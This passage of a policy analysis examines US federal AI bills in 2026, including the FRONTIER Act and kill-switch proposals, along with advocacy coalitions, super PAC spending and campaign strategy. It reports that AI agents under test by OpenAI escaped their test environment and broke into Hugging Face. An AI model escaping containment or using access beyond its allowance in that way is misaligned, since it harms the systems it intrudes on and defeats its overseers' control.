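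### The Hugging Face breach and the bills around it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, seven weeks after the date on the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The printed text is dated 22 July, so the sponsors had little time to change it in response to the breach, but they did change how they presented it. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said that an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week" and that such incidents should not stay behind closed doors. In June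 she had defended the draft mainly as a way to avoid fifty different state laws and keep ahead of China. This is a clear example of coupling, since she attached a new problem to an existing proposal.

| Federal bill | First text or announcement | Relation to the breach | Latest position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune-Klobuchar accountability bill | November 2023 | Drafted before; under revision afterwards | Original lapsed in January 2025; sponsors had not released the new text by mid-September 2026 |
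| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | September 2025 | Before | No floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act | June 2026, as part of the larger draft | Drafted before, introduced after | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | Introduced after | Pending; Representative Lieu plans to keep pressing it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September 2026 | After | Pending |
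| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September 2026 | After | Pending |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The newer bills were mostly narrower. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct a federal standards agency to write guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Its sponsors introduced it so soon after OpenAI's disclosure that they may have started work on it earlier, and SB 1047 had included the same idea in 2024.

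Birkland's account explains these bills better than Kingdon's, because most of them addressed the kind of harm people had just seen. The proposed ban on superintelligence is an exception, as it went far beyond the breach.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill places its heaviest duties on the few developers above its highest revenue and spending thresholds. Each would have to hire an independent verifier, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to assess continuously whether its precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to the verifier's judgement. Verifiers could examine unredacted company records at any time.

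A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per day.

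No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. This clause also protects companies. LawAI had warned about officials using legally questionable powers that were not written with frontier AI in mind and gave the affected company no due process.

The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control. A suspension would have been harder to justify. The Secretary would have needed to find a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A break-in at one company doesn't clearly meet that standard, though officials might have argued that the same agents could attack a hospital network or a bank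 next.

The introduced bill also narrowed the freeze on state laws to those covering catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described the freeze as lasting three years, like the one in the June version, but the section-by-section summary of the July bill contains no time limit.

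These changes won over some safety organisations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. It also asked that state laws stay in force until the federal rules replacing them were ready. Otherwise, state rules could lapse while the new Under Secretary was still writing regulations, for which the bill allows 180 days.

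### Why Congress did not act before the elections

Public attention rose again in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. By then the House had one working week left before its election break.

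The politics stream was the main obstacle. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Mike Johnson, who largely controls which bills reach the House floor, said companies could regulate themselves. In the Senate, Thune, by then majority leader, was still revising his bill with Klobuchar and was unsure it would get "any traction". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. But on 15 September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see a solution that would get a vote.

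To move faster, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent on 16 September for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. Under that procedure, a single senator's objection can stop a bill. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill any other way before the elections "would be impossible".

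Supporters of federal rules also disagreed among themselves. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Preemption divided Republicans too. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 98 of the 203 state legislators who signed the June letter against the freeze were Republicans.

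Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders on 16 September asking for an urgent response to what they called "warning shots". *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) quotes their request that leaders advance the "dozens of bipartisan bills" that committees had already approved, along with others ready for committee. Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu all signed, though they were sponsoring different bills, and the letter did not single out one of those bills for a vote or say which measure Congress should adopt first.

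Opposition from Trump and Johnson was probably enough to stop any strict bill in September. The dispute over preemption mattered less than it might have under a president who wanted to sign a bill, because the sponsors never got as far as offering changes to the clause in exchange for votes.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), described the agreement as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

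The accord and the FRONTIER Act both rely on outside auditors, but only the bill would have the government license verifiers, fine companies that break the rules and allow a dangerous model to be suspended. A company that signed the accord can back out without breaking any law.

Biden's White House had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, in July 2023, before it issued an order with mandatory reporting. In 2026 Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who rejected Trump's "hoax" description, suggested a similar sequence, in which the industry would write its own rules and Congress would then put some of them into law. If Congress does so, the accord will have served as a first draft. But Kingdon's account also allows for officials to treat the promises as a solution and lose interest. The accord can't have caused the House's failure to act in September, because House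 members had left Washington by the time the companies signed.

### What the Democratic majorities change

The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56-44 majority in the Senate. The result is not a clear mandate for frontier AI rules, because the exit poll that found AI weighing heavily on voters' choices grouped AI with data centers. According to Crowell & Moring, voters also approved more than 40 local and state ballot measures restricting data centers, which suggests that some of the concern was about electricity bills and construction.

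From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes, and can compel company executives to testify. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee and has proposed enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. Scott Wiener will move from California's Senate to the House and wants independently verified federal safety standards. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, the National Law Review reports. The companies can refuse, but from January the committees could respond with subpoenas.

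Trahan changed the FRONTIER Act soon after the election. Her outline of 19 November sets a minimum for state rules instead of a maximum, broadens incident reporting, and adds disclosure and audits for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues.

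The change makes sense in the new House, where Democrats no longer need Republican votes and many Democrats disliked the ceiling. It could hurt the bill everywhere else, because a single national standard was the main thing it offered Republicans and technology companies. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House, 31 more than the Democrats' confirmed total. Even a bill he would sign needs votes from some Republican senators to end a filibuster. Republicans who share Roy's dislike of preemption might accept the floor, but that doesn't mean they would vote for audits.

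Democrats also disagree about what to pass. National Law Review lists proposals ranging from federal technical standards to a bank-style charter that AI companies would need to operate.

Control of AI policy within Congress has changed less than control of the chambers. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when systems malfunction, but a caucus cannot approve bills or issue subpoenas. Baumgartner and Jones would expect modest change for this reason, since the existing committees have so far kept control of AI policy.

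### Whether a window can be identified in advance

Critics charge that researchers can identify a policy window only afterwards. If a bill passes, researchers say the window was open, and if it fails, they say the window was closed or that nobody coupled the streams properly. Because this explanation fits either outcome, it doesn't explain why a bill passed or failed.

Researchers can answer this criticism by recording the state of each stream before they know the result. For a federal AI law, they could count the problem stream as open if committees are holding hearings on a specific danger. They could count the policy stream as ready if a complete bill has sponsors from both parties and its main supporters have stopped fighting over its central clause. They could count the politics stream as open if leaders in both chambers have promised a vote and the president has not threatened a veto.

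By these measures, Congress in mid-September 2026 had an accepted problem, a half-ready proposal and unfavorable politics, so Kingdon's theory would predict no law. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act despite opposition from the president and the Speaker, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. A law written from scratch in the weeks after the breach would have counted against his claim that successful proposals need years of preparation. The failure of an agreed bill that had willing leaders and someone pushing it would also have counted against the theory.

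None of these things happened, but this supports the theory only weakly, because anyone who knew that Trump and Johnson opposed regulation could have predicted the same outcome without the concepts of streams or windows.

Some people made correct predictions. Whittlestone wrote in 2025 that an incident could bring interest back. On 16 September, Everett and Gold called the window before the elections "essentially shut", but Gold had reported gathering momentum six days earlier. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had said in July that the window was closing, though people in politics often use the term only to urge others to act quickly.

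A better test of Kingdon's account was under way at the end of 2026. In November a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China strengthened support for several existing bills to restrict chip exports. Both Johnson and Jeffries favoured adding restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. Supporters therefore had an urgent problem, finished text and a bill likely to pass, although Trump's administration had approved some of the sales. If Congress still leaves the restrictions out, Kingdon's account will be harder to reconcile with that outcome than with the failure of AI safety bills.

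Testing the theory on the safety bills also requires a deadline, because without one its supporters can say that the window has yet to open. The Exxon Valdez spill led to a law after 17 months, and the same interval after the Hugging Face breach ends in December 2027.

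## Advocacy coalitions and the money behind them

A policy window may close within weeks, but many of the people who tried to use it have worked together for years and will try again. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith called such groups *advocacy coalitions*. In the 1980s and 1990s they developed a framework for predicting which demands a coalition's members will trade away and which they will defend.

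### Three layers of belief

*Deep core beliefs* concern basic values, such as how to weigh liberty against security or whether future generations matter as much as people alive today. They apply to every area of policy, and Sabatier thought changing one was about as hard as a religious conversion.

*Policy core beliefs* apply those values to a single field. They cover how serious a problem is, what causes it, and how to divide authority between government and the market or between national and state governments. *Secondary beliefs* are narrower and cover most questions about policy instruments, such as which agency should enforce a rule or where to set a threshold.

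Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted that allies would agree closely on the policy core and less closely on secondary matters. Under pressure, allies would give up secondary demands before admitting that a core belief was wrong. While the core beliefs stayed in dispute, the two sides would keep much the same members for a decade or so.

Suppose two campaigners believe that frontier AI could kill thousands of people and that companies won't prevent it unless government makes them. One prefers licences and the other prefers audits, but each could accept the other's choice. A third doubts the danger but supports audits because she owns an auditing firm. If the bill no longer requires audits, she has no reason to keep supporting it. She belongs to an alliance of convenience, like the bootleggers who support a Sunday liquor ban alongside Baptists.

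Distinguishing a coalition from an alliance of convenience requires evidence from several disputes, preferably including one in which a member's interests conflict with the shared belief. A single vote or letter isn't enough, because both kinds of group would produce the same signatures. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith also expected companies to change position more easily than groups organised around a cause, whose members joined because of its beliefs. Altman's reversal on licensing fits that expectation.

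The framework works best in established fields. Campaigns for frontier AI laws were about three years old at the end of 2026, too recent to test a prediction that spans a decade.

### Five camps

| Camp | Main concern | Position on state AI laws | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups focused on catastrophic risk | Loss of control over AI, mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks | Most want strong federal rules that states may exceed | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project |
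| Consumer and civil rights groups | Harm to people now, including fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes | State laws are the main protection people have | Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Cause |
| Conservative family groups | Children's safety and technology companies' influence on family life | States should be able to protect families | Institute for Family Studies |
| Companies and investors favouring one light national rule | Innovation, competition with China, the cost of differing state rules | Federal law should replace them | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
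| Companies favouring stronger rules | Severe risks from frontier models | Support for the stricter state laws | Anthropic |

The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes the split between the two leading AI companies. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic wants stricter rules and has supported state efforts in California and New York.

In the framework, beliefs about how to divide power between Washington and the states usually belong to the policy core, but they may be less fundamental for some of these camps. A group that mainly fears a runaway AI system could accept the loss of state laws in return for a strong enough federal one. A consumer group that relies on states to act against many harms would lose more from the same deal.

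### The fight over state laws

The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation overstates how much senators agreed that states should keep their power to regulate AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the ten-year moratorium, voted with the majority. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version with him, then turned against it and moved to remove the whole provision. After that, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain from voting for a measure that was going to lose.

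Their actions after the vote are better evidence of their beliefs than the vote itself. By the time of the Obernolte-Trahan draft, they had shortened the freeze and accepted federal duties, but they kept pressing for one national rule. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith would expect this of a coalition whose core belief is that AI needs a single national market. A company that simply wanted to comply with fewer laws would also do this.

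Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* reports that Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised a letter to congressional leaders in which more than 130 organisations opposed the draft. The signatories ranged from the service workers' union SEIU and the Consumer Federation of America to the Center for Biological Diversity and the women's rights group UltraViolet Action. They argued that only states were protecting the public from AI harms. They also argued that the few regulatory laws that had passed were deliberately compatible, so the conflicting patchwork that companies complained about did not exist.

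A union and a conservation group can both sign such a letter while holding different views of AI, because each only has to prefer the existing state laws to the draft. The letter therefore shows a wide alliance, and at most suggests a coalition inside it. Some members did keep working together. Demand Progress had campaigned against the earlier moratorium, and its political arm joined Common Cause and Public Citizen in signing another letter that September.

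The July version of the FRONTIER Act was harder for the safety groups to take a position on because it combined a narrower freeze on state laws with serious federal duties. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute could accept that exchange, while other safety groups insisted on a federal floor. They agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to give up to reduce it, so state authority is probably a policy core belief for some of them and a secondary belief for others.

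### The letter of 16 September 2026

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, when senators were still discussing a federal AI law. They made three main demands in the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They wanted government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. They wanted independent evaluators to examine advanced models, and audits to be compulsory. They also wanted federal law to set a strong floor and leave states free to go further.

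The signatories came from three of the five camps. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. All endorsed the statement that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity."

Consumer advocates and a conservative family group signed a claim about extinction three years after critics had called such risks a distraction from present harms. The claim concerns how serious the problem is, so it belongs to the policy core. Their signatures are the best evidence that an alliance against preemption was turning into a coalition. But signing takes little effort, and some groups may have accepted the extinction claim in order to get the demand about state laws.

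The letter mentions neither licensing nor a compute threshold. It also leaves open which agency would write the standards, which developers they would cover and what would happen to a model that failed its evaluation. Two very different bills could therefore meet its demands:

- One could require a federal licence before a developer trains any model above 10^26 operations, with an independent audit before release.
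- The other could have an agency write testing standards, require a yearly independent audit and fine developers that break the rules, without ever letting the agency block a model.

Some signatories had made much more specific proposals on their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation has a plan for government examiners. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode sponsored SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. The signatories left these tools out, as the framework predicts for allies whose disagreements are secondary.

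The letter is more precise about who should hold power. Disclosure rules like those in S.B. 53 would not meet its demands, because developers write their own safety plans under that law. The White House accord that six companies signed thirteen days later would not meet them either, because it was voluntary.

Breadth probably did reduce precision somewhat, but the letter against the June draft had over 130 signatories and still made an exact demand to reject one bill. Groups can ask for the same vote against a text for different reasons, but to propose a law they have to agree on what it should contain. Timing may also explain the general wording, because senators had not released a text and the signatories presented their demands as a minimum. A researcher could test these explanations by coding many letters for the number of signatories, the detail of the request and the stage of the bill.

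### How AI policy becomes partisan

Party loyalty could cause divisions within these camps. Schiff, with Robin Jacobson and Kaylyn Schiff, surveyed state legislators and traced AI laws enacted in three states to find what triggers such divisions. They emailed the survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%.

| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
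|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Formal government regulation is the best approach | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties mostly agreed that AI posed a problem, and 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. The parties disagreed more about the role of government and about subjects that already divided them, such as policing. Republicans gave much more weight to the views of private companies.

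The large gaps between the parties are more reliable than the apparent agreement, because the survey could easily miss a modest difference. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on their answers would be about 15 percentage points. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be unusually open to the subject.

Two Illinois bills show how people who agree on a problem can still disagree about the policy for addressing it. In 2019 both parties supported requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. Some Republicans voted against it, although it contained no penalties.

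In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on party lines. A bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes the next year, even though it was stricter. It covered schools as well as the police, and all six academics who testified supported it. Schiff and two other researchers call this *subsystem shopping*, in which campaigners attach a new issue to a policy area where the divisions between parties favour them.

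An alliance of convenience backed Idaho's 2019 law that opened to public inspection the tools that help courts decide whom to release before trial. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, helped to draft it. Bail reformers wanted to replace cash bail with such tools, and that threatened the insurers' business. Other supporters were concerned about secret algorithms and civil liberties. The sponsor dropped a requirement to prove that the tools were free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

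This research complicates the prediction that allies will bargain over policy instruments. A Republican and a Democrat may agree that a model is dangerous but be unable to compromise on a licensing agency, because their deep core beliefs about the size of government conflict. Disclosure avoids that dispute, but agreement on it may be shallow, since Republicans may accept it to prevent stricter rules while Democrats may see it as a first step towards them.

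All the laws in the study passed before ChatGPT's release, and none dealt with frontier models. Because the researchers examined only enacted laws, they could not observe partisan conflicts that killed a bill.

### What companies and other groups told the EU

Company preferences are easier to compare in Europe, where the European Commission asked many organisations the same questions. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed a consultation held from February to June 2020, the year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. They kept 505 of the 1,216 responses, excluding those from private citizens, those from organisations outside the EU and those that did not identify the sender.

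On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated the importance of six concerns, such as danger to safety, and six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers and used a regression to estimate the typical score for each type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
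| Academic or research institution | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than others and wanted looser rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Businesses also differed more from everyone else in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. Their estimated support for requirements fell from about 4.4 in countries with the weakest sectors to 4.1 in those with the strongest.

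The high scores don't show that companies would have accepted a strict law, because a company can sincerely support regulation in general and still oppose each costly version of it. Respondents could call human oversight important without committing to it, and they were not asked what they would pay for it. In written comments, the European branch of the trade group CCIA argued that strict liability for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation."

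Tallberg and colleagues did not measure who worked with whom, so their groups are types of organisation, not coalitions. An average for technology companies would hide a split like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Two campaign networks

The American split became much more visible when wealthy donors began spending on elections. A *super PAC* is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose federal candidates, as long as it does not coordinate the spending with them. It must disclose its donors, but these can include non-profits that keep their own donors secret.

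Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a federal framework instead of state rules, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). It works through two affiliated super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt a March 2026 White House framework that would override state AI laws, according to *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's* (Common Dreams, 2026).

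Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, which supports stricter regulation. Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The $40 million was half of what the non-profit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

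*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending Anthropic's donation on elections, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, the group can use other donors' money for election advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the networks.

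By 14 October 2026, Leading the Future's main committee had received $75.98 million and paid out $52.16 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). It reported no direct spending on candidates because it had given $47 million to other committees. Adding that sum to those committees' own spending would count the same dollars twice. Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

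| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending on the 2026 elections** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| **Backed candidates who won seats in Congress** | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| **Spending on Alex Bores's primary** | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published shortly after the vote. They may rise, since committees were still submitting their post-election reports on 3 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Both networks spent much less than Musk, who gave $486 million, or the crypto industry's Fairshake, which spent $166 million.

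### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member and former Palantir employee, sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future started advertising against his campaign for Congress in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that same month, after negotiating changes that weakened it.

Beating Bores in 2026 could warn other legislators against sponsoring a law like his, though it would not repeal his. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter technology laws, accused the network of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet on AI safety, as quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

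Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 39% to 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, took 10%. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) gives several reasons for the result unrelated to AI. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, endorsed Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Much of the campaign concerned Israel.

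Governor Hochul, who signed RAISE, also endorsed Lasher over the law's sponsor. Her endorsement need not reflect her view of the law, since Lasher had been her policy director, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*.

Bores lost by four points, but the effect of the AI money cannot be determined from that result because the two networks spent on opposite sides. Two hypothetical cases would both produce the same loss. Suppose the attack ads lowered his margin by 3 points and the supportive ads raised it by 5. Without either, he would have lost by 6. If the attack ads instead lowered his margin by 6 points and the supportive ads raised it by only 1, he would have won by 1 without them.

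The attack had other consequences that are easier to trace. OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, says he began donating because a rich group was trying to silence politicians. By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. Some of that money would have come anyway, but the threat gave these donors a reason to organise. Bores signed the September letter to the Senate three months after his defeat.

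### What the money may have bought

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time, and Public First's won 59% of the time. The gap mostly reflects which candidates each group chose to back. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

Across all House and Senate elections in 2026, the side with more outside money won 230 (69%) of the 332 two-candidate races called by mid-November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). Donors like to back likely winners, so the money did not necessarily produce these victories. For example, Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 helping his opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed", but he might have lost heavily even without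 the advertising.

The losses are just as hard to interpret. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. But her defeat doesn't show that voters were punishing AI money, because Republicans lost across the country, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to anger over the cost of living and the war in Iran.

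Money is more likely to matter in primaries, because voters can't rely on party labels to choose between candidates. Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly won her North Carolina primary after Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. In a race that close, the spending could have made the difference, but so could many other things, including her incumbency.

Few of these contests were about AI policy. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) found that AI-funded advertising usually avoided the subject. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found contradictory messages. One ad from Leading the Future's network praised Utah Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican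 as a "MAGA warrior".

The money could still influence winners in office, through gratitude or fear of the next campaign. The early signs are mixed. McAdams called for federal guardrails after his victory. Byron Donalds, whom the network backed with over $2 million in Florida's race for governor, endorsed state AI regulation. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed innovation and competitiveness. That is closer to what the donors wanted, but he may already have held this view.

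Leading the Future also doesn't need a majority to benefit, because a handful of grateful senators could help block or weaken a bill. Public First's allies have to get one passed.

A vote on preemption in the new Congress would allow a better test. Researchers could record what each member had said about state AI laws before receiving support, then compare funded members with unfunded members of the same party who had similar districts and views. If funded members moved towards their donors' position more often, that would be evidence of influence. The comparison would still miss legislators who decided not to introduce a bill after seeing what happened to Bores.

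## Whether to press for one measure or keep several in play

A campaign with money and allies still has to decide whether to put all its resources into one measure, as the sponsors of SB 1047 did in California, or support several and work on whichever is advancing.

The argument for pressing one measure has three premises:

1. Openings for legislation are short, so campaigners must choose before one arrives.
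2. Legislators adopt what someone has already drafted.
3. A movement with a divided message loses.

The argument for keeping several in play also has three:

1. Nobody yet knows which rule works.
2. Early choices are hard to undo.
3. Advisers lose trust when a confident claim fails.

All six premises could be true at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are four possible rules and only one would prevent serious harm. If a group puts all its effort behind one rule, that rule has a 20% chance of passing. A group that picks blindly has a one in four chance of picking the right rule, so its chance of getting a law that works is 5%. If it spreads its effort and each rule has a 6% chance of passing, its chance of getting the law that works is 6%, which is slightly better.

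A group that is 60% sure it has found the right rule should concentrate on that rule, because doing so gives it a 12% chance of getting the right rule passed. If lawmakers ignore anyone who asks for four things, and each rule's chance falls to 2%, even picking one rule at random is better than pressing for all four. The decision therefore depends on how much anyone knows about the rules and how much a campaign loses by dividing its effort.

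### Short openings and finished drafts

Openings are short, as supporters of the federal AI bills found in September 2026, and making a law takes much longer. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he estimated that a bill introduced that May with massive support might produce working regulations by October 2027. Congress would need at least six to nine months, and then an agency would have to hire staff, write the rules and give companies time to comply.

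This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that a group should prepare only one bill. Green-Lowe's group prepared several. Its main proposal was a model law that would require private audits of frontier models and let a government office block a release if an audit was inadequate. In 2025 it also drafted narrower bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier AI. It endorsed about a dozen bills by other people and, according to Green-Lowe, persuaded three congressional offices to strengthen their drafts, though none of those drafts became law.

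The second premise is also sound. Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance* lists many "orphaned" policies, ideas that nobody has worked out in detail or promoted to politicians. But drafting takes staff, and the Center never had more than ten employees. A small group may be able to finish one serious bill or sketch five, and legislators can only vote on the finished one. A large coalition is much less constrained because its members can draft different bills.

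### What a divided message costs

Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that experts have more influence on policy when they act together. They worry about a split between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its long-term dangers. If the two groups quarrel in public, officials may treat them as rival interest groups and discount both.

Their evidence comes from three older technologies. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public dispute in 2003 that reduced a complicated field to two opposing camps. Biologists working on recombinant DNA did better after they met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety standards. Scientists who opposed missile defences largely agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defences.

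Three chosen cases can't establish a general rule, and unity may be easier to achieve when a policy is already likely to succeed. The cases also don't show that the experts had to unite behind a single measure. A community can agree on a list of measures, as the ten House members did in September 2026 when they asked their leaders to advance dozens of bills, even though they were sponsoring different ones.

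Division does the most harm when supporters of one bill work against another. Safety groups that insist on a federal floor and those willing to accept a ceiling on state laws can each reduce the votes for the other's version. Groups that separately promote whistleblower protection and incident reporting don't have this conflict, since a legislator can vote for both measures.

### The dispute over funding

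In spring 2025 Green-Lowe appealed for donations, warning that the Center would otherwise have to close. He then published six more posts arguing that people who fund work on AI catastrophe spend too much on research and too little on persuading lawmakers.

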